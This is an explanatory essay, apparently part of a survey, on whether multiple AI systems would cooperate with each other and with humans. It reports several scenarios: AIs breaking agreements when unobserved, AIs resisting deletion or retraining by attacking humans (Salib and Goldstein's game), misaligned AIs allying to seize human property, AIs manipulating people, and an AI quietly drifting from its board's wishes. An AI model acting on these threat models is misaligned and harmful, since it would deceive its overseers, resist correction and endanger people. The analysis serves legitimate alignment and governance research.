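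Dai has suggested that merging AIs may not need to write out their utility functions. They might isolate the parts of their networks that encode their values and build a successor that maximises a weighted average of those parts' outputs. He adds that they would probably still have to look inside the networks to decide how to weight the average. An AI whose values were spread throughout its network might be unable to isolate them.

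Millidge (2025), in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop, is more hopeful about inspection. People have to judge one another by words and facial expressions, but AIs might examine each other's internal states directly, which could make deception almost impossible. This would require detection to improve faster than deception. The AIs would also have to agree to be inspected, and an AI that allowed full inspection would reveal its weaknesses to a rival as well as its intentions.

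An AI that breaks a bargain may also be harder to punish than a person who breaks a contract. The person has one body and usually a known address, while the AI might leave copies of itself on computers around the world and return under another name.

### Does competition wear cooperation away?

Even if today's AIs could enforce a bargain, later AIs might be less willing to keep it. Hendrycks argues that natural selection will shape AIs much as it has shaped animals. Selection can occur without genes, as long as individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AIs are likely to meet these conditions, because users adapt them to different tasks, developers base new versions on old ones, and companies copy whatever works best.

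Hendrycks expects the most successful AIs to be selfish, meaning they spread their own kind at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will have a reason to copy it. An AI that kept its agreements only when someone was watching would have a similar advantage.

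Even a small advantage from breaking agreements could matter quickly. Suppose one AI in a million breaks agreements when it can, and such AIs multiply 1% faster per generation than honest ones. After about 1,400 generations, they would be as numerous as the honest ones. That would take about 35,000 years with human generations of 25 years, but less than four years if AIs produced a new generation every day.

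Millidge also expects fierce competition between AIs but argues that it need not leave a single winner. Plankton compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced all the others. One reason is *frequency-dependent selection*. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. Millidge compares this to a coalition forming against someone who is trying to take over. Competition can also favour cooperation directly, because a group whose members work together can beat individuals who fight each other. Millidge thinks affection, friendship and anger at cheats evolved this way.

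Frequency-dependent selection preserves variety, but not necessarily honesty. Suppose the payoffs are again 3, 5 and 1, but an honest AI now gets 2 when it meets a cheat. If cheats make up a share q of the population and AIs meet at random, honest AIs average 3 − q and cheats average 5 − 4q. These averages are equal when q is 2/3, so cheats would multiply until they made up two-thirds of the population, and everyone would average about 2.3 instead of 3. If honest AIs got 0 from meeting a cheat, they would die out.

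Reputation can stop cheats from spreading. Suppose honest AIs recognise a cheat half the time and refuse to keep the bargain with it, so that both get 1. A rare cheat then averages 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, the same as an honest AI. If honest AIs recognised cheats more than half the time, a few cheats could not spread.

The outcome depends on the conditions under which AIs compete. Millidge lists six conditions that helped cooperative values evolve in humans, and considers how AIs might differ.

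| Condition | Why it helped humans to cooperate | How AIs might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition could restrain any individual | One AI might outgrow all the others |
| Positive-sum interactions | Both sides could gain from a deal | AIs that each pursued a single goal would have less to trade |
| Ways to prevent cheating and deception | Groups developed values that helped them to catch and punish cheats | AIs might monitor each other so well that they no longer needed these values |
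| Memory and reputation | Cheating made later deals harder to get | AIs might remember everyone's conduct indefinitely |
| Good communication | Large groups could negotiate | AIs might exchange internal states directly |
| Limited computing power | People followed general rules such as "do not steal" | AIs might calculate in every case whether betrayal would pay |

Several of these differences would make bargains more secure, even if AIs lost some values that we admire. AIs that could read each other's minds might keep every agreement without being honest in the way a person is. The loss of roughly equal power is the most serious danger, because an AI that soon expects to dominate the others has little reason to fear their retaliation. But as Millidge points out, an AI can be "more powerful than anybody" without being "more powerful than everybody". The others could still restrain it together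 if they kept their agreements with one another.

A critic in the discussion of the talk objected that cooperating because it is useful is very different from being friends. A child who has learned to ask their parents for lifts soon stops when asking is no longer useful, and an AI that cooperates for its own advantage could drop its allies just as easily. Someone who replied largely agreed, saying that competition can produce goodness but doesn't always, and that cooperation among AIs need not include humans.

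Hendrycks and Millidge disagree less than they seem to. Hendrycks is mainly concerned with how AIs will treat humans, and accepts that evolution sometimes produces cooperation, as it has among ants. He also thinks that unprecedented worldwide coordination could hold back natural selection among AIs. A bargain that controlled which AIs anyone could build or copy might do this, but it would have to take effect before selection favoured AIs that would break it.

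### Newcomers, copies and drift

An agreement between today's AIs doesn't bind one that somebody builds next year. If the newcomer is strong enough to do damage, the others have to give it a share or spend resources containing it. An AI that expects powerful newcomers also has less reason to keep its present agreements, since it can't count on the future rewards. The original parties could reserve a share for newcomers, or forbid anyone to build a powerful AI without their joint consent. A ban would protect the bargain, but it would give the existing AIs control over everyone else.

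An AI can create newcomers by copying itself, which would strain any rule that gave each AI an equal vote, as it would with digital minds. Tying each AI's share to its property would be safer, but an AI that acquires more chips can run more copies, which can then acquire still more chips. The critic who raised the point about friendship considers this an important reason to doubt that competition between AIs would preserve such values.

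Millidge thinks copying could also remove an old limit on cooperation. A pharaoh who wanted to conquer new land had to send a general, who might decide to become pharaoh himself. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Large groups of AIs might then act together much more closely than any empire has, or even combine into a single larger mind, as cells once combined into animals.

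This works only while the copies want the same things. Computers can copy a program exactly, but an AI that keeps learning will change, and copies with different experiences may change in different ways. If each generation of successors has a 99.9% chance of keeping the agreed values, the chance that those values survive 1,000 generations is only about 37%. Regularly comparing the AIs with a stored original would help, as long as the later AIs agreed to be corrected.

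Distance slows such checks. The nearest star system, Alpha Centauri, is more than four light years away, so an AI on Earth would wait over eight years for an answer from a copy there. Millidge suggests that an AI might decide not to send a copy that far if it expected the copy to develop different values. The rate of drift would then limit how far any one set of values could spread.

A merged AI could have the same trouble internally. Millidge calls it "mind cancer" when part of a large mind begins to reproduce for its own benefit, as a tumour does in a body. The AIs that merged would have no separate assets left to respond with.

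## Can shared laws do the work of shared values?

People who distrust one another's values still sign leases and share roads, because courts and police give them a reason to follow the same rules. If AIs joined such a system, they might live in peace with one another and with humans without anyone having to combine their utility functions. Law could also provide the outside enforcement that many bargains between AIs lack.

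The economist Robin Hanson has long argued for this view. He compares living in a future run by very capable AIs to having to retire in a foreign country. You would have few skills to offer, so you would look for a country that respected your savings and kept crime down, and you wouldn't much care what its people valued. Humans who owned property could likewise live comfortably on the income, so long as the AIs obeyed the law. Hanson expects the AIs to obey it if they also use it to keep the peace among themselves, because an AI that robbed a human would weaken the system that protected its own property.

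In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson replies to the philosopher David Chalmers, who warned that humans could not expect to survive in the long run alongside powerful AIs indifferent to them. Hanson thinks part of this fear is an instinctive fear of strangers, left over from a time before trade and treaties. Another part is the fear that richer AIs will outbid us for scarce things, such as houses with a sea view. He considers this a poor reason to want AIs to share our values, since AIs that preferred mountains would leave us more of the coast. He takes war and theft more seriously, but thinks nations have reduced them mainly by learning to make commitments and monitor one another, and that empathy played little part. He therefore proposes that humans and AIs live intermingled, so that many alliances include both, and that similar institutions settle disputes among AIs, among humans and between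 the two.

### Why an AI that doesn't care about us might obey

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, has given two responses to Hanson. One is that shared values could be worth far more than trade, because having the whole world economy try to please you is worth much more than being able to trade with it. Law is enough if we only want AIs to leave us alone while they pursue their own interests, but people who hope to give AIs human values want AIs that care how our lives go.

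Grace still expects law to matter more in practice, because outsiders can't easily check an AI's values. An inspector can, with some effort, find out whether a company gave its workers their breaks, but it is almost impossible to tell whether the company's policy on breaks was the best one by everybody's values. Most people will have no part in building the AIs around them, so they will need rules simple enough to check. Grace makes an exception for an AI that quickly becomes more powerful than everyone else combined. Only its builders would then have any influence, and the values they gave it would matter most.

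Grace's other response explains why even an uncaring AI might obey the law. It answers the argument that a powerful AI should take a person's property whenever the property is worth more to it than the cost of taking it plus anything the person would have produced. Grace points out that this argument considers only one AI and one person. Where there are many AIs, law works as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being robbed. Robbers would have to recruit most of the group, measured by power, before somebody reported the plan. If they succeeded, they would belong to a smaller group that has shown it will turn on its weakest members.

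Fear of this precedent would protect a small human share of wealth much better than a large one. Suppose twenty equally powerful AIs own 99% of the world's wealth and humans own 1%. If the AIs divide the humans' property equally, each AI's share rises from 4.95% to 5%. The robbery isn't worth it if it adds more than one percentage point to each AI's chance of later losing everything, because a 1% chance of losing that 5% share cancels the gain of 0.05 percentage points. But if humans own half the wealth, each AI can double its share from 2.5% to 5%, and only a risk above 50% would deter it. The most dangerous time may therefore be when AIs already hold most of the power and humans still hold much of the wealth.

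The AIs will fear the precedent less if they regard humans as a special case. Grace warns against any obvious line at which the law might stop applying, such as separate legal systems for humans and AIs. If there were such a line, each AI could expect the others to join an attack on humans and to stop there. A wide range of AIs, including mixtures of human and machine, would make the line less obvious.

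Grace also asks whether law is stable among humans only because they feel for one another. She suggests looking at groups that many people wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. She thinks such groups usually fare much better than they would without law, but says she hasn't looked into it extensively.

### A patchwork quilt

Hanson and Grace are concerned mainly with preventing theft and violence. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues want common rules to handle moral disagreement as well (*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, 2025). They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that people who reasoned well enough for long enough would agree on a single ethics. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is their main example of a proposal that relies on it.

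Leibo and colleagues take their title from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing together a large quilt of many colours. Each patch is a community with its own norms, and the stitches are courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. These can keep communities together even when people dislike the results. Someone may accept a judge's ruling because the procedure was fair, or obey a law because the state will enforce it, as the US government enforced school desegregation. Others comply because they benefit from the system or out of habit.

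Leibo and colleagues propose many specialised AI systems instead of one that has to suit everybody. Communities would shape the norms of the AIs they use, within limits set by the wider society. The AIs would get much more information about their surroundings and would keep learning from people's approval and disapproval. Users, developers, platforms and regulators would share authority over them. Leibo and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove the desire for power from every AI or human, so they put more hope in institutions that stop any one AI or group of people from dominating the rest.

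In the river valley, each town's AI could follow local customs about land, and a water court could settle disputes between the towns. Nobody would have to set a relative value on orchards and herons, but the court would still need a rule for dividing the water. If the rule favoured the oldest claim, the town that settled first would get more water, and if it gave every resident an equal amount, the larger town would. Choosing a rule would therefore have much the same effect as choosing how much weight to give each town's values. But people may accept a court's rule as fair, or at least as settled, even when they would never agree on a formula for combining their values.

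The approach also relies on some values that nearly everyone shares. Leibo and colleagues accept that peaceful disagreement often depends on widely held norms, such as the condemnation of war crimes. They recognise that a powerful AI might manipulate or ignore the feedback meant to guide it. In response, they aim to design decentralised feedback that grows stronger when someone tries to manipulate it, but they have not yet done so.

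### A truce or a shared commitment

To judge how long such an arrangement would last, we can use the distinction the political philosopher John Rawls draws in *Political Liberalism* (1993) between a *modus vivendi* and an *overlapping consensus*. A modus vivendi is like a treaty that rival states each keep only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought that rulers should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where they tolerated each other because neither could win, either side would have stopped tolerating the other once it was strong enough.

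In an overlapping consensus, each party supports the common rules for its own moral reasons. A Catholic might support religious freedom because she thinks forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because he thinks people should run their own lives. They still disagree about God, but neither would abandon religious freedom if their side gained a majority.

Several of the reasons that Leibo and colleagues give for obeying disliked laws, such as fear and self-interest, support only a modus vivendi. So do Hanson's and Grace's reasons for AIs to obey. A modus vivendi among many AIs would be more stable than one between two churches, because the others could unite against any AI that pulled ahead in power. But it would not protect humans from a change that suited most of the powerful AIs.

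An overlapping consensus would require each AI to have a reason to respect the law even when it could safely break it. Humans sometimes have such a reason. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an article on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that people may feel bound by an agreement even after the other side has done its part and can be of no further use to them. The article argues that an AI could get every practical benefit of being reliable without this sense of honour. Such an AI would have no reason to keep a promise once the benefits ran out.

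Developers could try to train AIs to value keeping the law for its own sake. This would be a much narrower form of alignment than teaching an AI everything humans care about. The forest AI would not need to like cities as long as it did not seize the land under them. Developers would still have to distinguish real respect for the law from good behaviour under observation, and to specify which law the AI should respect. An AI that respected whatever law was in force would accept a new law, properly enacted by other AIs, that took away everything humans owned.

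### Property and contract rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that giving AIs some legal rights would make humans safer. They consider AIs whose goals differ from their owners' and that could do great harm but couldn't be sure of winning a war against humans. Under current law such an AI is property, so its owner may delete or retrain it at any time, and has good reason to if another AI would be more useful. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, and the authorities would side with the owner.

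Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks, trying to disable the other permanently, or leaves the other alone. The AI's payoff is listed first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

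Protecting AIs from deletion or forced changes to their goals doesn't reliably help either. In Salib and Goldstein's example, such protection moves 1,500 from humans to an AI that obeys them. The AI then prefers obeying (1,500) to war (1,000), and humans prefer exploiting it (3,500) to leaving it alone (3,000). But suppose a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999. That wouldn't be enough to give the AI the more than 1,000 it would need to prefer obeying and leave humans the more than 3,000 they would need to prefer exploiting it. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw a right that took so much from them, and the AI would know that.

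Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes. A court could enforce a deal of this size, but it couldn't enforce a promise by either side never to destroy the other, because the winner would leave no court to hear the case. For contracts to be useful to the AI, it would also need to own what it earned and be able to sue anyone who damaged it. Corporations already have these rights.

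Salib and Goldstein suppose that each side earns 3 from every deal. After 1,667 deals each has 5,001, slightly more than a successful surprise attack would bring. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the game then looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

War is still possible in this version, because an AI that expects humans to attack does better by attacking too. Suppose lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side. The AI will prefer to trade only if it thinks humans are at least 50% likely to trade too. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. So the rights don't remove the need for trust, but peace requires less of it as trade becomes more valuable.

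The calculation also leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just increase the number of deals needed. That is true only if both sides are very patient. With a discount factor of δ per deal, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, the series is worth 3,000, so no number of deals is enough. With one deal a day, both sides would have to value a gain a year away at about 80% or more of the same gain today. More frequent deals would require less patience.

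A more serious problem is that Salib and Goldstein set the attacker's total payoff at 5,000 no matter how long the two sides have traded. An AI that had already earned 6,000 would presumably keep it and could still attack for more. Peace therefore depends on future trade, not past trade. If the AI expected to have no use for humans after next year, it would have a reason to attack next year, and humans who foresaw this would have a reason to attack now.

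There is some evidence that trade discourages violence between humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less conflict between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities where the two groups had a history of trading. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases the two sides had similar abilities and could expect to remain useful to each other.

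Critics object that a game with two players and two choices is too simple. The human side includes rival companies and governments, which may not want the same thing. For example, a company that shuts down an AI gets most of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk that the AI will retaliate. The two sides also have many options between war and leaving each other alone, such as spying, sabotage and lobbying. An AI with property rights might not need to attack if it could gradually buy control.

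Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that they have simplified, and suggest that the first AI with general intelligence might be a single player, because its copies would share its goals and it might crowd out investment in rivals. But if there are several different AIs, they can trade with one another. Suppose a deal with another AI is worth 300 and a deal with a human is still worth 3. Each AI then has a much stronger reason to keep the peace with other AIs than with us.

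### Would AIs leave humanity out?

Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences with different utility functions sharing the world with humanity, and thinks they would naturally cooperate with one another but not with us. Superintelligences might verify promises by reading one another's code. Humans can't reason reliably about such code and have no code of their own to show. An AI could therefore promise never to use a certain weapon against anyone who had verifiably made the same promise, and humans would not qualify.

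*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that the AIs might not need to talk to each other to cooperate. Two criminals who know each other very well can give the police the same alibi without agreeing on it beforehand, because each can guess what the other will say. A third criminal they hardly know can't join in. Humans would be in the third criminal's position, since they couldn't predict the AIs' reasoning well enough to take part.

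Yudkowsky's claim doesn't depend on a sudden leap in AI abilities. AIs might spend years obeying human law because they would lose a war against humans. Once they could win together, they could agree on new rules among themselves. If they found a human-style legal system useful, they could set up one that excluded humans.

Critics of Hanson compare this to colonial history. European powers fought one another constantly, yet they divided much of Africa, Asia and South America among themselves more or less peacefully. A Native American who expected to benefit from the laws that kept the peace among Europeans would have been disastrously wrong. The comparison partly supports Hanson and Grace, because Europeans drew the kind of line between themselves and others that they warn against. But it also shows that a formal place in the law may offer little protection. The United States signed treaties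 with Native American nations and broke many of them once it was strong enough.

On the opposing view, AIs have no particular reason to side with one another. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series on otherness and control in the age of AGI, criticises Hanson for assuming that legal and social incentives will still protect humans when AIs hold most of the hard power. A commenter on the essay defends Hanson by arguing that clever people could probably defeat everyone else in a fight, but never try because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a group. AIs might be just as divided, the commenter says, and future conflicts might set some humans and AIs against other humans and AIs. Another commenter replies that without many robustly aligned AIs, the result for humans could be much the same whether or not AIs unite.

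*Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, expresses the hope that a variety of AIs will reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) raises a similar worry about this idea, which is that the AIs might restrain one another very well and still act like an unchecked government towards humans. The post's author expects an outcome somewhere between this and the one the book hopes for.

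The analogy between AIs and clever people is weaker than it looks, because clever people need everyone else's work and can't prove their intentions to one another, while AIs might not have these limits. AIs could rob humans together without feeling like a group, as long as they expected to profit and trusted one another not to turn on each other afterwards.

### When nobody needs the humans

Salib and Goldstein accept that giving AIs rights won't protect humans who have nothing left to trade. They think humans may reach that point later than many people expect, partly because of *comparative advantage*. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do 100 units of research or service 10 pumps, and a person can do 1 unit of research or service 2 pumps. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 10 units of research for each pump it services, while the person gives up only half a unit. If the AI gives the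 person 2 units of research for each pump the person services, both gain.

Trade can therefore still benefit both sides, but the AI may gain more by seizing the person's resources. In an eight-hour day, the person services 16 pumps, which saves the AI 160 units in exchange for 32, a net gain of 128. If the land and energy that support the person could run the AI for two more hours a day, seizing them would gain it 200. Hanson himself observes that when cars replaced horses, most horses could no longer earn enough to cover their keep.

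Once human labour is worth less than the resources that keep humans alive, trade no longer gives AIs enough reason to leave us alone. Law would then have to protect humans as Hanson's retired property owners, and we would have to rely mainly on Grace's argument from precedent. In the example with twenty AIs, robbing humans who own 1% of the wealth is a bad deal only if it raises each AI's risk of being robbed later by more than one percentage point. AIs that could bind themselves to respect one another's property would face almost no such risk. The better AIs are at cooperating with one another, the less they need a law that also covers us, and if they merged, as Dai expects, they would need no law among themselves.

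Humans would be safer if AIs found it hard to make binding commitments. AIs might then keep a familiar legal system because agreeing on another would be risky and leaving humans their 1% would be a small sacrifice. This is more likely if AIs develop gradually under existing law and no single advance lets some of them replace it. But a legal system can survive while some of the people in it lose its protection. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and seized their assets. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones, as Grace's argument would predict, but the Inquisition continued.

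Humans would be in a stronger position if some of the powerful AIs cared about them. A commenter on the post about AIs allying against humans argues that AIs with random goals would conflict with one another, while partly aligned AIs would tend to unite around humanity because it is what they have in common. If five of the twenty AIs put their human principals' interests first, anyone planning to rob humans would have to fight or buy off AIs with a quarter of the group's combined power. Robbing humans who owned 1% of the wealth would hardly be worth the effort. But those five AIs would protect humans because of their values, and the law would mainly help them find allies.

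## Is it enough that each AI serves its own people well?

An AI that puts its principals first can help defend them against other AIs. But giving everybody such an AI wouldn't guarantee everybody's safety, because an AI's loyalty to its own people doesn't determine what happens when it meets AIs that are just as loyal to others.

*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of four AIs arranging medical aid after an earthquake. A charity's AI tries to send help where the need is greatest, two governments' AIs each try to help their own citizens first, and a logistics company's AI tries to keep costs down. All four share the goal of delivering the aid. But even if each served its principal faithfully, planes could be left waiting on the runway because the governments' AIs couldn't agree about airspace. If they did agree, the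 supplies might go mainly to the stronger government's citizens.

### Production that nobody controls

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person or system is mainly responsible. In one, technology companies develop software that can do managers' jobs, and businesses that use it outpace those that don't. Before long, highly automated firms in construction, utilities and manufacturing trade so much with one another that they need nothing from anyone else. Critch calls this network the *production web*.

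The web supplies people with plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to bring a legal case against it. Even the companies' board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time people are sure that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines don't.

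Critch then changes the details, but the story ends the same way each time. Engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies, and countries with strict rules relax them because they are losing business to countries with loose ones. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning that it tends to continue when somebody disrupts part of it and doesn't depend much on who carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, no matter who is in front. It might be easier to keep one person away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's mind than by stopping that person alone.

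Competition to produce more keeps the production web heading in the same direction. One intervention is to give every AI a strong preference against pushing people aside. Another is to reduce the competitive pressure and help companies and countries cooperate. Critch considers both valuable and arguably necessary, but thinks technical researchers who worry about extinction have neglected the second.

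### Would aligned AIs let this happen?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the companies in the story aren't aligned with their shareholders. Competition might force even an aligned company to automate fully and reinvest most of its income, but it doesn't explain why the company would then stop using its wealth as the shareholders wished. If oxygen were running out, an aligned AI would work as hard to secure it as other AIs worked to secure electricity. It would also foresee the danger, warn its board and help the board reach an agreement with other companies, whose AIs would be giving similar warnings.

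Critch replied that the board might tell its AI to stop consulting it, because meetings slow the company down and its rivals have stopped holding them. The AI warns that its decisions will drift away from what the board wants, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop running their companies this way, but none manages to arrange it. Critch thinks the main failure is the lack of agreement between the boards. Christiano considers the AI clearly misaligned, because it keeps the board happy from one decision to the next while moving further and further from what the board really wants.

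Some of this disagreement is about words. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns against rounding a high degree up to perfection. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives less than 10⁻⁴³, whereas rounding it up to 1 first gives 1.

Another participant in the discussion suggested an example in which a small flaw does great harm. Two AIs each care nine-tenths about human values and one-tenth about controlling resources. Write each AI's utility as 0.9H + 0.1C, where H measures how well things go for humans and C measures the resources that AI controls. Suppose that an AI can seize 40 units of resources from the other, and that each seizure lowers H by 4. The AI that does so gains

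0.1 × 40 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.4,

whatever the other does. If both do it, their seizures cancel out, H falls by 8, and each AI is 7.2 units worse off. Two AIs that could make a binding agreement would avoid this, as Christiano would expect. Two that couldn't would do great damage to something they both mostly cared about.

Critch and Christiano also disagree about how much it costs to look after people while competing. Christiano thinks it costs very little. He guessed that if one group reinvested 95% of its income and everybody else reinvested 99%, the group's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to the reinvestment rate, the share would fall by only about 31%.

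Critch agrees that the disadvantage is small in the long run but worries more about the early years. People with ordinary values may copy or invest in organisations that care only about power, because that is the easiest way to keep up. The production divisions of rival organisations may then reach deals easily, since more output is a simple goal, while nobody manages the more complicated agreement needed to protect human values. Christiano asked why these divisions would cooperate so well, since an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would fall behind one that sold them. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. But companies that cared about people could make the same deal, so this doesn't explain why those companies would lose.

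Carl Shulman supported Christiano by arguing that only a few governments would have to act. The United States, its allies and China produce much of the world's output, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If honest AI advisers told their leaders that everyone was about to die, the leaders would have the motive and the power to prevent it. Critch estimated a 10% or greater chance that a gradual race of this kind would cause extinction this century, and about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world.

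Critch also describes a faster disaster. Two countries build systems to detect attacks and retaliate with everything they have. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In the discussion, a critic of Shulman's view imagined a version with well-meaning AIs that are bad at military bargaining. Leaders trust the AIs because they are better than humans at so many other things, and the AIs persuade them to make threats that later set off a war. Shulman doubted that leaders would hand over such decisions completely and irreversibly, and expected an AI that powerful to forecast the risk fairly well.

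A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. He described his story as similar to Critch's in many ways, and he presents it as a failure of alignment. Both stories depend on misalignment and poor coordination together, because people with more time could correct their AIs, and people with better AIs would have less to fear from competition. In practice, Critch and Christiano disagree about where another researcher would do the most good. Critch thinks companies will work on alignment anyway, because they want their systems to do what they are told, so he would have newcomers work on bargaining and cooperation. Christiano answers that the companies in the story try to control their systems and fail, which is a reason to work on alignment.

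### Separating control from cooperation

Oliver Sourbut, Lewis Hammond and Harriet Wood formalize this distinction in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024). In a *delegation game*, several principals each hand their decisions to an agent, and the agents then deal with one another. The paper separates problems of control, between an agent and its principal, from problems of cooperation among the agents. It then divides each kind into problems of preferences and problems of competence.

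| | Preferences | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Does the AI want what its principal wants? | How good is it at getting what it wants? |
| Cooperation | How similar are the AIs' goals? | How well do they work together, given those goals? |

Suppose the AIs in the river valley each want exactly what their town wants, but they fail to find the slopes plan and settle for a fence. Each town gets 5 when it could have had 8, and better alignment between town and AI wouldn't help. Now suppose both AIs value pumping stations for their own sake. If they cooperate perfectly, they may cover the valley with pumps and leave each town with 2. The towns would then be better off if their AIs cooperated less. Improving cooperation among AIs is therefore risky until they serve their principals well.

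Sourbut and colleagues use proofs and simulations to show how these measures together affect the principals' welfare. Their framework makes the disagreement between Critch and Christiano about the production web more precise, but doesn't settle it. Christiano expects that an AI aligned with its owners and competent enough to run a company will also be competent at cooperation. Critch expects cooperation to lag behind.

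### Phantom bookings

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives a more everyday example. One Friday evening in San Francisco, three competing AI booking systems reserve tables that nobody may want, to have more seats for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms raise prices because demand seems high. Although every system has done its own job flawlessly, fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables while hundreds of people can't get dinner.

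An *equilibrium* is a pattern of behaviour that nobody has a reason to abandon alone. A society may have several possible equilibria, some much better than others. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation as the process by which a society reaches good equilibria and avoids bad ones. On this definition, one AI can't be cooperative by itself, however well it performs its task.

We can add some illustrative numbers. The table gives the value that one booking AI obtains for its users.

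| | The other AIs book honestly | The other AIs make phantom bookings |
|---|---|---|
| This AI books honestly | 8 | 2 |
| This AI makes phantom bookings | 9 | 4 |

Phantom bookings are better for an AI's own users whatever the other AIs do, so all the AIs make them and everyone gets 4 instead of 8. If restaurants charge a deposit that costs an AI's users 1.5 when it makes phantom bookings, the bottom row becomes 7.5 and 2.5. Each AI then does best by copying the others, so there are two equilibria, one where all the AIs book honestly and one where they all make phantom bookings. A city where phantom bookings are already common will stay in the second. A deposit that costs users 3 changes the bottom row to 6 and 1, which makes honest booking the better choice whatever the others do.

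Trivedi and colleagues blame such failures partly on how developers train AI. The standard mathematical model of an agent, a *Markov decision process*, includes a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a will change the state of the world from s to s′. But people, institutions and other AIs adapt to the agent, so the probability depends on the agent's policy, π, and becomes P_π(s′ | s, a). For example, booking early may have worked in all the past data but may stop working once thousands of AIs do it. Others also have more reason to change a pattern when an AI exploits it more aggressively.

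Trivedi and colleagues argue against relying on a cleverer AI to predict how others would adapt. They say that no past data describe a world that contains the new AI, that people may react to the predictions themselves, and that there are too many combinations of responses to work through. They add that people may reject even an accurate forecaster's decisions if they had no chance to contest them.

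These are good reasons to doubt that an AI could foresee everything, but it doesn't have to. Phantom bookings will predictably lead restaurants to overbook, and an AI that really served its users could propose a deposit. But it couldn't impose one alone, and it would lose users if it booked honestly while it waited for the other AIs to agree. Some bad equilibria also suit all the principals involved. Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned, without communicating, to set prices above competitive levels. The sellers had no reason to complain about the higher prices, which were paid by buyers who had no part in the arrangement.

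### Copying the winner

Even if competition can't be stopped, people with aligned AIs might at least avoid losing ground. Christiano examined this possibility in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that whatever strategy a misaligned AI uses to gain influence, a group of humans with similar resources and aligned AIs can use a similar one to gain about as much.

Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources and a misaligned AI controls 1%. The humans can divide into 99 groups, each as powerful as the AI. If each group can do whatever the AI does, there is no reason for the AI to end up with more than any one of them, so humans should keep about 99% of the influence. They can copy the AI's way of acquiring land or computers without adopting its goals, and decide later what to do with them.

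The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. The players can't both win, so the second player has no winning strategy.

The assumption has important exceptions, many of which Christiano recognised:

- Aligned AIs may be slower, weaker or more expensive than misaligned ones, so people may have nothing equally good to use.
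- Humans need food, air and a narrow range of temperatures. An AI that can do without them could release a deadly virus, and copying that strategy would be useless.
- A misaligned AI could manipulate people into giving up their influence or changing their values.
- An AI could threaten people with suffering and have nothing comparable to fear in return.
- People may refuse to let their own AI follow a strategy that they don't understand.

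The last of these creates a dilemma for designers. If the AI respects its principals' refusal, they may fall behind, and if it overrides them, they have lost control of it. The AI could explain its plans more clearly, but some good plans may be too subtle to explain in time.

The assumption is also only about shares, so it can hold even while the total shrinks. A booking AI that copies its rivals' phantom bookings gets 4 for its users instead of 2, but each AI's users would have had 8 if none of the AIs had started making phantom bookings. Likewise, two towns that copy each other's pumps may each keep half of a river that is running dry.

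### Losing influence gradually

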